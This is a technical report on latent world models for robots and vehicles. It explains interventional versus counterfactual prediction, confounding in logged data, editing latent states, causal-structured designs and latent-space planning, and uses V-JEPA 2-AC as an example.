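# Simulating alternative actions in latent causal models before a physical system acts

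## Background: latent states, causal models and three kinds of question

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a system's state changes under a given action. A robot arm, car or underwater vehicle with such a model can predict the results of several candidate actions and compare them before it moves. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds, on which they can try out an action before performing it. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory traces the modern term back to Craik in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), and notes that researchers still do not agree on what it covers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts systems called world models into renderers, which generate images; simulators, which predict changes of state; and planners, which propose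 actions. Comparing actions before a machine moves requires a simulator in this sense.

People often use the word "counterfactual" for two questions that require different information. One is what an action would do if the machine took it now. The other is what a different action would have done in a past event, such as a collision under investigation.

### From sensor data to a rollout

A machine in the physical world never observes the full state of its surroundings. The usual mathematical model of this is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the machine takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s' with probability P(s' | s, a), and the machine receives an observation, such as a camera image or a set of wheel speeds, that reveals only part of s'.

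The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the few components that most world models use to deal with this. The first is an encoder, which compresses sensor data into a short list of numbers. These numbers are the model's latent state, the internal variables it infers from the data and uses for prediction. In an influential 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the encoder turned each image of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. The latent state may leave out things that matter. A single image may hide velocity, for example, as noted in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of alternatives to an action whose outcome is known. So encoders often work on a history of observations and past actions instead of one frame.

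The second component is a transition function, which takes the current latent state and an action and returns the next latent state, or a probability distribution over next latent states. One common design, the recurrent state-space model, splits the latent state into a deterministic part that stores memory and a random part that represents uncertainty. Other designs use transformers or diffusion models. Many systems add a reward predictor, which scores how desirable a latent state is. Some add a decoder that turns latent states back into images, but a planner can work without one. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in Go and chess without reconstructing observations. Realistic images are also weak evidence of a good simulator, because a video generator can produce realistic futures without accurately tracking the hidden quantities that affect an action's result.

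To produce a trajectory, called a rollout, the model predicts the next latent state, uses that prediction as the starting point for the next action, and repeats this for a chosen number of steps. A planner scores the rollout by adding up the predicted rewards, usually with less weight on later ones: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. It scores every candidate sequence of actions this way, picks the best, typically executes only the first action, and then plans again from the new observation. Because each step after the first starts from a prediction, small errors can build up.

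### Structural causal models and interventions

A transition function trained on recorded data captures which events followed which. Researchers use structural causal models to state precisely when it also captures the effects of an action. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) defines a structural causal model as a set of equations Xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ), where paᵢ is the set of direct causes of the variable Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is a noise term that covers everything else that affects Xᵢ. The noise terms are independent of each other, and the arrows from causes to effects form no loops. In each equation, the causes determine the effect, and not the other way around.

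For a machine that acts on its surroundings, three equations cover a single time step:

- a = π(h, u): the policy π picks an action from the recorded history h, possibly with some randomness u.
- s' = F(s, a, e): the physics turns the present state, the action and a hidden disturbance e into the next state.
- o = g(s, v): the sensors turn the state into an observation, with sensor noise v.

This report separates e from v, as Yu and Inamura (2026) do in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*. The separation is worth keeping because a gust of wind moves the drone, while camera noise only makes the measurement of its position less accurate.

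An intervention, written do(a), sets a variable to a constant, replacing the equation that normally determines it. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) uses this strict definition, which leaves every other equation unchanged. In the list above, do(brake) replaces the policy equation with a = brake. The factors that used to influence the choice of action no longer do, but the action's physical effects stay the same. Buesing and colleagues use a broader definition that also allows a new function in place of the constant, which can represent replacing an old driving policy with a new one.

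The hidden disturbance e is an unobserved influence on a single transition, such as a gust or a water current, that is not determined by the action. Other unknowns last longer, like the mass of a closed box or the friction of a floor. The disturbance and these longer-lasting unknowns together make up the hidden situation, which is the same for every action being compared. When a whole manoeuvre is treated as one transition, e can stand for the entire hidden situation.

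Buesing and colleagues show that any partially observed decision process can be written as s' = F(s, a, e), where the current state s, the action a and the noise e fully determine the next state s'. The method is to move all the chance into e. For instance, if a crash happens with probability 0.3, e can be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with a rule that the crash occurs whenever e is below 0.3. Such a number may not correspond to anything real. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) identifies this issue as central to a long disagreement between the statistician Philip Dawid and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who assumes that the added variables always have a realistic interpretation. The dispute matters little when e is a physical condition such as a current or a patch of ice, but it matters more when a modeller introduced e only to make the equations deterministic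 and then wants to hold it fixed while changing the action.

### An illustrative case: brake or swerve

The following example and its numbers are invented. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards an obstacle 25 m ahead. It can brake in its lane or swerve into the next one. Two facts are hidden from it. Grip, the friction coefficient between tyre and road, is 0.8 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3. A vehicle that the sensors cannot detect occupies the next lane with probability 0.1, independently of grip.

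Friction limits the car's deceleration to the grip times 9.81 m/s². If the brakes act at once, the stopping distance at high grip is 15² / (2 × 0.8 × 9.81), or 14.3 m, and the car stops in time. At low grip it would need about 38 m, so it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 0.3 × 9.81 × 25) = 8.8 m/s. We assume that swerving clears the obstacle at either grip, which is generous on a slippery road, and ends in a crash only if the next lane is occupied.

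| Grip | Next lane | Probability | If the car brakes | If the car swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | free | 0.63 | stops in 14.3 m | no crash |
| 0.8 | occupied | 0.07 | stops in 14.3 m | crash |
| 0.3 | free | 0.27 | hits the obstacle at 8.8 m/s | no crash |
| 0.3 | occupied | 0.03 | hits the obstacle at 8.8 m/s | crash |

Adding up the rows gives a crash risk of 30% for braking and 10% for swerving. These figures weight every crash equally, which a real safety analysis would not do.

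### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three layers, corresponding to seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues named these layers the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the first two with medicine: seeing covers what a symptom reveals about a disease, and doing covers whether aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining covers what would have happened if one had acted differently.

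The equation s' = F(s, a, e) separates the three, because F is the same in each and only the treatment of e changes.

Ordinary prediction belongs to the first layer. It concerns the outcomes that tend to follow in the recorded data, either overall or among the records in which someone took action a:

P(s' | s, a) = Σₑ P(s' | s, a, e) P(e | s, a)

The last factor is the distribution of hidden disturbances among the cases where that action occurred, which can differ from their distribution in general. Suppose the car's training data came from human drivers who looked over their shoulders and swerved only into an empty lane, but the logs did not record what they saw. No logged swerve would end in a crash. A model fitted to those logs would put the risk of swerving at 0%, which would be a correct prediction for those drivers.

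An interventional prediction is the distribution of outcomes if an action were imposed, over all hidden situations still possible:

P(s' | s, do(a)) = Σₑ P(s' | s, a, e) P(e | s)

Now the disturbances keep the probabilities they have before anyone chooses. A car that swerves without seeing the lane meets the hidden vehicle 10% of the time, however well the human drivers did. The gap between 0% and 10% is due to confounding, where an unrecorded cause influenced both the logged action and its outcome. Without confounding, and with enough data on each action, the two formulas agree. Some world-model research does not make this distinction sharply. For example, *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) treats intervention as a spectrum of ways to give a model inputs that were never observed, and relies on the model to generalise to them.

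A counterfactual is the outcome that another action would have had in an event whose actual outcome is known. In an example from *Counterfactual World Models*, a boat sets off on a heading and an unseen current pushes it away from the predicted average position. Its final position is therefore evidence about the current. The counterfactual question is where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current, which is F(s, a', e) with e unchanged. Answering it requires first inferring the hidden situation from what happened, a step called abduction. In the car example, if the car brakes and hits the obstacle at 8.8 m/s, grip was 0.3, so only the last two rows of the table remain possible.

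Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, a proposed world model for robotic manipulation that has an experimental design but as yet no results, put this in a compact form. One simulation program serves all three questions. What differs is the distribution from which it draws the hidden situation:

| Question | Hidden situations drawn from |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | those that accompanied action a in the data |
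| Interventional prediction | those still possible given the history before the action |
| Counterfactual | those still possible given the history, the action taken and its outcome |

### Before the action there is no outcome

The last row of that table requires an outcome, and a car 25 m from an obstacle or a robot arm that has not started to move does not have one yet. Comparing candidate actions by their expected results before acting is therefore an interventional question, even when a paper or product description calls it counterfactual. *Counterfactual World Models* describes the interventional question as the one an ideal world model answers before acting. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) also separates the two by time, with interventional queries typically about the future and counterfactual queries about the past. *Individual Causal Inference with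 Structural Causal Model* (2025) puts the difference in everyday English as roughly that between "if I had done X" and "if only I had done X".

Much of the literature uses "counterfactual" more loosely than this. Zidan and colleagues give "What would happen if I turned left instead of right?" as an example of counterfactual reasoning, though a planner considers this question before making either turn. Later in the same survey, they tie counterfactuals to an observed trajectory. Yang and colleagues call the difference in score between a candidate plan and the current one the "counterfactual advantage", both before and after the machine acts. They note that the average of this difference is an interventional quantity.

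The confusion has practical consequences in driving, where developers have presented videos of alternative manoeuvres as counterfactuals. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a recording in which a car approaches an intersection and a red car then emerges from a side street. They ask what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. A world model that receives only the new trajectory and the footage from before the red car appeared has no basis for including that car, so it may generate a plausible video of a different event. That video is the wrong answer for an accident investigator but not a defect for a planner, because at the moment of decision the red car was only one of several things that might have been waiting in the side street.

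The two kinds of claim also differ in how they can be tested. To test the 30% and 10% figures in the car example, one could stage many approaches on a test track, randomly choose whether to brake or swerve in each, and count the crashes. No comparable test exists for a claim about a single past event, because only one action was taken.

The two crash risks, one for each action, are interventional predictions, and so is the 20-point difference between them. Another quantity that matters before acting is how often swerving would crash in a situation where braking would have been safe. It does not fit neatly among interventional predictions because it depends on both outcomes in the same hidden situation. Yang and colleagues prove that separate predictions for each action, however accurate, do not determine this frequency. In the car example, readers can get it from the table only because the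 table stipulates both outcomes in every row.

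## When a latent model can be intervened on

A modeller can intervene on a world model by setting the action or by setting a latent variable. A planner sets the action by giving the model a candidate action in place of the one the logged policy would have picked. Setting a latent variable means changing a quantity in the model's state, such as the friction of a floor or the presence of an object. The software returns a trajectory in both cases, but the trajectory shows what a real intervention would do only if certain conditions hold. These conditions differ between actions and latent variables, and they are much easier to meet for actions.

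### Setting the action

A model trained on logs learns P(s' | h, a), the distribution of next states among records with history h and action a. A planner needs P(s' | h, do(a)). Yang and colleagues give four assumptions that together make the two equal:

- Consistency: when the log shows action a, the recorded outcome is the one that imposing a would have produced.
- Modularity: imposing an action replaces the policy equation and leaves the physics as it was.
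- Support: the training data cover the action in question, in the situation in question.
- No hidden confounding: once the recorded history is known, the logged action carries no further information about the hidden situation. This holds if the policy computed its action from the recorded history plus independent randomness.

To prove this, let e stand for the whole hidden situation. As in the formulas given earlier, both predictions average P(s' | h, a, e) over e, and modularity makes that factor the same in both. Only the weights can differ. They are P(e | h, a) for the logged action and P(e | h) for the imposed one. The logged action was a = π(h, u), where u is randomness unrelated to e. With h fixed, the action depends only on u, so it carries no information about e. Therefore P(e | h, a) = P(e | h), and the two predictions are equal. The modeller does not need to observe e.

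An invented example shows the condition holding and failing. A boat is crossing a bay. Over the next minute, a current that no instrument records will either push it 60 m east or not run at all, and the two are equally likely given the recorded history. The boat can hold its course or steer west. Steering west would move it 60 m west in still water.

| | Still water | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | on the line | 60 m east |
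| Steer west | 60 m west | on the line |

Imposing "hold course" leaves the boat 30 m east of its line on average, and imposing "steer west" leaves it 30 m west. The true average effect of steering is therefore 60 m.

Suppose the logs come from an autopilot that chooses its actions from the recorded camera footage, with a little random variation. The footage may show the boat drifting, so over the whole log the autopilot steers west more often when a current is running. But among moments with identical footage, only the random variation determines whether it holds or steers west. The current runs in half of those moments whichever action the autopilot took, so the model learns the correct averages, 30 m east for holding and 30 m west for steering.

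Now suppose the logs come from a skipper who can feel the current, which the camera does not record, and who steers west whenever it runs and at no other time. The boat ends every logged minute on its line. A model fitted to these logs predicts them without error but learns that steering has no effect. A planner using this model would treat steering west in still water as harmless and put the boat 60 m off its line. If the skipper misjudges the current one time in ten, the boat ends up on average 6 m east of the line when she doesn't steer and 6 m west when she does, so steering appears to have an effect of 12 m. More logs of the same kind would make the 12 m estimate more precise but no closer to the true 60 m.

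The current is hidden from the model in both cases, so hidden variables alone do not cause the problem. Yang and colleagues distinguish partial observability, which leaves the hidden physics uncertain, from confounding, which also requires unrecorded information to reach the policy. A model trained on the autopilot's logs correctly assigns a probability of one half to the boat ending up on its line and one half to it ending up 60 m away.

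A latent model can fail this condition even when the recorded history satisfies it, because the model conditions on a latent state that compresses that history. If the autopilot used the footage of the drift to choose its actions and the encoder discarded that footage, confounding returns even though the logs are complete.

Support can fail even when the confounding condition holds. For example, an autopilot with no random variation always takes the same action for a given history, so its logs contain no evidence about the alternative. The model still predicts the outcome of the missing action by extrapolating from other histories.

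The equality covers one step. For a rollout, the conditions must hold at every step, with each new observation added to the history.

### Repairing confounded logs

The most direct fix is to randomise the choice of action. If the boat's computer sometimes chooses between holding and steering by a coin flip, the skipper's private knowledge no longer affects those choices, and their average outcomes converge on the true averages. But random actions take time and can be dangerous.

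Engineers can also record the information available to the policy. With a current meter on board, they can average the outcomes of each action separately for still water and for a running current, then weight the averages by how often each condition occurs overall. For the skipper who errs one time in ten, this gives ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30 m west for steering, which is correct. The method fails for the skipper who never errs, because she never steered west in still water, so there are no outcomes to average for that case. Recording this information removes confounding only where the data cover each action under each value of the hidden cause.

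In *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021) study what to do when nobody recorded the hidden cause. One of their examples is a robot car that learns from human drivers whose view is wider than its camera's. The drivers brake when they notice someone waiting to cross, before the person enters the camera's view. In the logs, pedestrians appear after the drivers brake, so a naive learner could conclude that it can avoid hitting people by never braking.

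A worked example has a door, two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should press A, which works 60% of the time, against 40% for B. Suppose she learns by watching a sighted person who presses A in 90% of the red cases and 40% of the green ones. On these figures, the door opens for the sighted person in 77% of A presses and 80% of B presses, so the raw success rates favour B even though A is the better choice for her.

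The confounded record still puts bounds on each button's success rate. The sighted person pressed A and opened the door in 54% of all cases. In the 30% of cases where they pressed B, the record does not show whether A would have worked. A's true success rate therefore lies between 54%, if A would have failed in all of those cases, and 84%, if it would have worked in all of them. The same reasoning gives 24% to 94% for B. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which button is better, but they can correct an estimate from a small experiment. If the colour-blind person presses A ten times and the door opens five times, she can raise her estimate from 50% to 54%.

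Gasse and colleagues' method achieves this without calculating the ranges. It fits one latent model to the confounded logs and the learner's own trials, and requires both to share the same physics, so that only the policy can differ between them. They tested it on the door and one other toy problem, using 512 logged samples and a growing number of trials. It needed fewer trials to approach the true transition probabilities than a model that ignored the logs or one that pooled all the data as if there were no confounding. The journal version, *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that naive use of confounded logs made learning less efficient. In general, a learner cannot recover the causal model without any trials of its own.

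*Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) trains a network to infer the hidden variable from the learner's own exploration data, which the learner's policy collected without privileged information. It then applies that network to the expert's recorded trajectories.

Engineers cannot tell from logs alone whether the data are confounded, because that depends on how the data were produced. They can usually list every input to an autopilot, so they can defend the assumption that its data are unconfounded. They cannot list every input to a human driver, so most human driving data are probably confounded.

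### Setting a latent variable

A planner that only compares actions does not need to edit the latent state, so no single number in that state has to represent friction. But to test how a plan would fare on a wetter floor, or with a pedestrian behind a parked van, engineers have to edit the latent state so that one physical quantity changes and the others stay the same.

Suppose that friction f and mass m are the only quantities that matter, and that the encoder stores them, in suitable units, as z₁ = f + m and z₂ = f − m. Both can be recovered, since f = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and m = (z₁ − z₂)/2. The transition function can learn to undo the mixing, so the model predicts exactly as well as one that stores f and m separately. But an engineer who lowers z₁ by 0.2 to simulate a slippery floor lowers both friction and mass by 0.1. The rollout then describes a lighter box on a slightly more slippery floor.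 Researchers call such a latent state entangled.

The mixed and unmixed versions make identical predictions, so better prediction does not solve the problem. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) discusses this for the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the encoded form of an observation instead of its pixels. The paper cites a result that, under a specific Gaussian model, a JEPA recovers the true latent variables up to an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection. Apart from scale, the mixing of f and m above is such a transformation, so a model can satisfy this guarantee, predict accurately and still be unsuitable for editing. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the more general point that, without further assumptions or interventional data, learning to predict observed transitions does not determine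 how a system responds to interventions.

Data collected by changing one thing at a time can distinguish the two versions. Suppose a laboratory sometimes swaps the floor under the same box and sometimes swaps the box on the same floor. Each swap changes one number if the model stores f and m separately, but both numbers if it stores the mixtures. A learner that selects the version with fewer changes will therefore recover friction and mass, though it cannot determine which is which or what units they are in.

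*Do-JEPA* (2026) states that interventions can identify latent causal variables where observations cannot, which is the premise of a line of research. Two well-known methods in this line, both by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, differ in how much information the learner needs. CITRIS (2022) learns from image sequences and needs a record of the variables intervened on at each step. BISCUIT (2023) doesn't need that record, but it assumes that the robot's action affects each variable through an unknown on/off switch, such as whether the robot touches an object.

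A robot arm that pushes a block intervenes on the block's position, but it usually can't change the block's mass or the table's friction. If mass and friction don't vary separately in the training data, the learner needs some other assumption to tell them apart. Engineers can vary both at will in a simulator. *Do-JEPA* does not attempt to recover causal variables or graphs from pixels, while *I Act Therefore I Am* studies when conditioning on actions is enough for a JEPA to recover them.

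### Designs that build in causal structure

In several designs, parts of the latent state correspond to objects and links between those parts correspond to physical influence, which is meant to make edits meaningful. A scene from Yang and colleagues, in which a robot arm faces a red block and a blue block, is useful for comparing these designs. If the arm pushes the red block, it slides into the blue one, but if the arm grasps the red block, the collision may never happen.

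An early design, Causal World Models (2020), inferred hidden physical properties for each object and used a structural model to predict the effect of an intervention. The red block's mass, for example, would be one of that block's latent variables.

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a causal module to existing world models instead of designing a new one. The module learns a sparse graph of which latent variables influence which others. The graph must contain no loops, and Yang and colleagues give the constraint that enforces this:

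tr(exp(B ⊙ B)) − d = 0

Here d is the number of latent variables and B is the matrix of link strengths between them. B ⊙ B squares each entry of B, which removes negative signs. The trace of the k-th power of this matrix adds up the strengths of all closed loops of k steps, and the exponential combines all values of k. Without loops, only the trace of the identity matrix remains, which is d, so the expression is zero only when the graph has no loops.

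Ding and colleagues measured how well models retrieved the correct counterfactual outcome. On a benchmark called Physics, the module raised the score from 11.0 to 41.0 in one setting, while ordinary prediction stayed competitive. That 273% gain is well above the average of 102.5% over eight pairs of models with and without the module, and Physics was the benchmark with the largest gains. The measure is a top-1 score, so, read in the usual way, the improved model still ranked a wrong outcome first in 59% of queries. Picking the right outcome from a set of candidates is also easier than predicting the speed of a collision.

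The module's graph connects a fixed list of latent variables. Yang and colleagues object that such a graph no longer applies when objects enter or leave the scene, and that it cannot naturally represent a contact that only a particular action creates. In the block scene, a push creates a link from the red block to the blue one, but a grasp may not.

*Causal-JEPA* (2026) represents each object separately. Training masks some of the objects, and the model has to reconstruct their encodings from the rest. TechTalks' *How C-JEPA is teaching AI the physics of the physical world* (2026) illustrates this with a baseball and a bat. A model that only extrapolates the ball's flight will miss the moment of impact. If training masks the ball, the model has to use the bat to infer where the ball went.

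The paper calls this masking a "counterfactual-like query", which is fair because masking resembles a counterfactual but does not remove the bat from the world. If the bat is masked but present, the ball still flies back, and a good model should infer from its path that something hit it, whereas if the bat is absent, the ball carries on. Masking teaches a model which objects are informative about each other, which is different from using the do-operator to replace an equation. The paper still reports strong gains in visual reasoning, with the largest on counterfactual questions, and planning performance comparable to that of models that divide the image into patches, using far fewer tokens. It acknowledges that performance depends on the quality of the object encoder, and that the inferred influences were not checked against data with known causal graphs.

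WhatIf, the design by Yang and colleagues, builds a new graph for each candidate action:

1. An encoder produces a vector for every object and robot part, along with its type, such as gripper, rigid object or support.
2. A template of which types can interact, together with a geometric check, rules out impossible links.
3. For a given action, one network decides which of the remaining links are active and another assigns each a signed strength. Both use the objects' states, the inferred physics and the action.
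4. A finer graph determines which parts of an object's state each active link transmits.
5. The model passes influences along the links and computes the state of each object at the next step.

The model uses the same networks for every pair of objects, so adding a third block adds computation but no new parameters. Links always run from one time step to the next, so the graph can't contain loops and doesn't need a constraint like the one above. For the push, the graph has links from the gripper to the red block and from the red block to the blue one. For the grasp, the model rebuilds the graph with the same inferred mass and friction, and the collision link between the blocks can disappear.

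The model makes the same prediction under both actions for an object that has no incoming link under either. If a cup stands at the far end of the table, the model predicts that the arm has exactly zero effect on it. This prevents an edit from spreading to unrelated objects, but if the network misses a real contact, the model will predict no effect on something the arm is about to hit. The design also reserves separate latent variables for properties of the scene, each object and each pair of objects. Training may not encode mass in the variable reserved for it, however, and quantities that share a variable can still be entangled.

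WhatIf has no reported results, so there is no evidence yet that the graph helps. The planned experiments copy a simulator's state, run a different action with the same random seed, and compare the outcome with the model's prediction. Where the simulator exposes its contacts, the experiments can also check the graph's links against them. One condition gives the data-collecting policy privileged information to test what happens when the no-confounding assumption fails.

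### Editing the hidden state of an ordinary model

Researchers can also intervene on a latent model without built-in structure. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether a single edit can put a recurrent model on a chosen alternative trajectory. The model has an undivided hidden state of 192 numbers and simulates two discs that move and collide in a two-dimensional arena. Its training data included both ordinary trajectories and trajectories in which one velocity component of one disc had a different value from a certain moment on.

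The method for editing the hidden state was derived from 1,024 pairs of cases that were identical except for one velocity component at step 7. The model was run on both cases in each pair, and the difference between the two hidden states was recorded. An edit moves the hidden state along the few directions that account for most of these differences. A linear formula, fitted on the same cases, calculates how far to move along each direction from the current positions and velocities and the requested change. In the test, the edit was applied once, and the model then ran for 12 steps without further observations or corrections.

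The edit failed their criteria with one or two directions. Four was the smallest number that passed, so they kept the number at four and trained three new models from scratch. The table shows the share of test cases in which the edited rollout met all the criteria.

| New model | Cases without a collision | Cases where the original trajectory has a collision | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | yes |
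| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | yes |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | no |

Two of the three models passed, which met the standard Liu and Chen had registered in advance. A random edit of the same size failed on all three models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong moment did not reproduce the effect. The directions found at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 without refitting. They also worked for changing both velocity components of a disc at once, although the formula had been fitted only on single changes. For models that had seen only single changes in training, the median success rate on these double changes was 90.1%.

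Position edits gave a different result. When Liu and Chen shifted a disc by 0.05 to 0.20 units, the edited rollouts passed the basic accuracy test, but so did control rollouts with no edit or a random edit. Passing the test therefore did not show that the position edit had worked.

The velocity edits produced the right motion even though the four directions are not cleanly separated physical variables. After a single step, less than 3% of the edit's measured influence remained within those directions, and the rest had spread through the hidden state. An entangled state can therefore be editable if one knows which combination of numbers to change. Liu and Chen could find that combination because their simulator supplied pairs of cases that differed in a single quantity, the kind of data that identification also relies on. The model also received velocity in its observations. The study did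 not test friction or mass, which would be harder because a model has to infer them. It also did not test video input, random disturbances or a robot that acts during the rollout, all of which would be harder too.

### Could an unstructured model do as well?

The case against explicit structure is that a monolithic model, one with a single undivided latent state, may learn the same physics if it has enough data and computing power. Structure also has drawbacks. Kim notes that finding objects in raw pixels is unreliable, and that dividing a scene into objects can fail with clutter, deformable materials and fluids.

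Some of the results above support this view. Liu and Chen also trained models only on ordinary trajectories. When they gave these models an observation with both velocity components of a disc changed, a median of 88.1% of the rollouts met the criteria. Training on single and double changes reduced the median error at the end of the rollout from 0.179 to 0.050, with the same architecture and training budget. This improvement came from the data, without built-in objects or a graph. However, the environment was easy for a monolithic model because ordinary trajectories of two discs already cover many combinations of velocities. *Causal-JEPA*'s planning results also suggest that object structure improves efficiency more than control.

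Kim expects structured models to outperform monolithic ones when test conditions differ from the training data. He predicts that monolithic models will do well on substituted actions they saw in training but deteriorate sharply with new objects and delayed effects, while structured models will deteriorate more gradually. The field has done little to test this prediction. When Kim rated ten representative world models by what their developers designed them to do, none had causal or counterfactual support as a primary aim, and only two had it as a partial aim.

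Kim also proposes a test that could settle the matter. Researchers would train monolithic, object-centric and causal models with the same amount of computation, then test them on interventions that training did not cover, including altered actions, changes to objects, changes to hidden state and delayed effects. They would score how accurately each model predicted the outcomes and whether it confined the change to the right part of the scene. If the monolithic models matched the others, he writes, the case for explicit structure would be overstated. For the block scene, researchers would train the models on two blocks and test them on four, with friction values outside the training range, and compare every prediction with a simulator run from the same starting state.

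Matching computation matters because a causal module adds capacity as well as structure, and either could produce a gain like the one from 11.0 to 41.0. If the monolithic model performed as well as the causal one, a planner could use it as it is, but an engineer who wanted to lower the friction in it would still have to find out which combination of numbers to change.

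## Simulating candidate actions in the same hidden situation

A planner has to compare actions without knowing the hidden situation. In the car example, grip is either 0.8 or 0.3, and braking is safe only at 0.8. The planner can draw many possible hidden situations, simulate each candidate action in them and average the scores. If it uses the same draws for every candidate, it can often find the better action with far fewer simulations.

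### From the history to the first action

For a model that represents its uncertainty about the hidden situation, the full procedure has seven steps:

1. The model turns the recorded history into a probability distribution over hidden situations. If the wheels have just slipped, for example, low grip becomes more likely.
2. The planner draws M hidden situations from this distribution. Each draw has one value for every lasting property, such as mass or friction, and a separate disturbance for every future time step.
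3. The planner proposes N action sequences, including a baseline such as the plan the machine is already following.
4. The model runs every sequence through every draw, which takes N × M rollouts.
5. The planner scores each rollout and averages each sequence's scores over the M draws. Subtracting the baseline's average gives the sequence's advantage.
6. The planner proposes new sequences that resemble the best ones so far and repeats steps 4 and 5, usually for several rounds.
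7. The machine executes the first action of the best sequence, records a new observation and starts again from step 1.

In step 5, the planner must average over the draws before it picks the best action. If it picked the best action for each draw separately, it would plan as though the car could observe the grip and the next lane. In the car example, it would then calculate a crash risk of 3%, because braking and swerving both fail only when grip is low and the next lane is occupied. The car cannot achieve that risk, and its better option is to swerve, with a risk of 10%.

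The procedure also scores each sequence as if the machine would finish it without adjusting to what it observes. But the machine replans after every action, and the first moments of braking would reveal a lot about the grip. Scoring fixed sequences can therefore undervalue actions that provide information or keep other options open.

Many planners use the cross-entropy method for step 6. It starts with a Gaussian distribution for each number in the plan, such as the braking force at each time step. The planner draws candidates from these distributions, scores them, and keeps a small share with the best scores, called the elites. The mean and variance of the elites then define the Gaussians for the next round.

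Suppose a robot should move its gripper 8 cm to the right but draws its first 100 candidates from a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The ten best will lie roughly between 6.3 and 9.7 cm, so the second round draws from a Gaussian centred near 8 cm with a standard deviation of about 1 cm. Later rounds narrow it further. By then the candidates differ by millimetres or less, and a little noise in the scores can put them in the wrong order.

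### A robot that plans this way

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot system from Meta that plans in latent space with the cross-entropy method. The developers trained its encoder on internet video, then froze it and trained a transition function with about 300 million parameters on 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The robot videos included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Human operators chose the logged actions, so confounding is possible.

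To set a task, a person gives the system a photograph of the desired result. The encoder converts the photograph into a latent state z_g, and the planner looks for the action sequence that minimises

‖ẑ − z_g‖₁

where ẑ is the latent state that the model predicts at the end of the sequence. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. When the developers timed the system, it planned one action ahead, tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and took 16 seconds per action. They limited each movement to about 13 cm because the training data contained few larger ones, which is the support condition at work.

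The developers tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data, running ten trials per task in each. For comparison, they fine-tuned Octo, a model that maps images directly to actions without simulating the results, on the same robot dataset.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
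| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These figures are rough because each task had only 20 trials. A measured rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. The pick-and-place tasks were also easier than they sound. The robot received two intermediate photographs as well as the final one and switched between them at fixed times, which divided each task into three shorter ones.

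Planning in latent space also saves time. When the developers ran the same search with Cosmos, a video generator, it took four minutes per action. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, estimates that V-JEPA 2-AC is about 15 times faster. It is about 150 times faster per candidate, because it tried ten times as many candidates in each round.

The score measures how closely the predicted scene resembles the photograph, as the encoder represents them. It is not a distance in metres or a probability of success. In one reaching test the correct move was 10 cm, but the score was best at about 5 cm. The robot can still reach its goal because it replans after each move. *V-JEPA 2* notes that the predictions also depend on the camera's position, which the developers chose by trial and error.

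The score depends only on the predicted final state, which matters for safety. If the arm knocked over a glass on the way, the score would change only as much as the fallen glass changed the final latent state. A moved shadow with the same effect on the encoding would count just as much. A planner that should avoid collisions therefore needs a separate penalty for them. *VJEPA* (2026) describes work by other researchers who reshape the latent space so that distances approximate how hard a goal is to reach. This helps the search but does not penalize damage.

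V-JEPA 2-AC also simplifies the procedure above by predicting a single latent state for each action instead of drawing several hidden situations. Its training minimises absolute error, which for a single number means predicting the median. If the car's model learned impact speeds this way, it would predict 0 m/s for braking, because the car stops in time in 70% of cases. It would predict 0 m/s for slightly later braking too, missing the 30% of cases in which the delay matters. *VJEPA* proposes a version that predicts a probability distribution, but according to *From Generation to Simulation*, researchers have so far verified it only in theory and in toy experiments.

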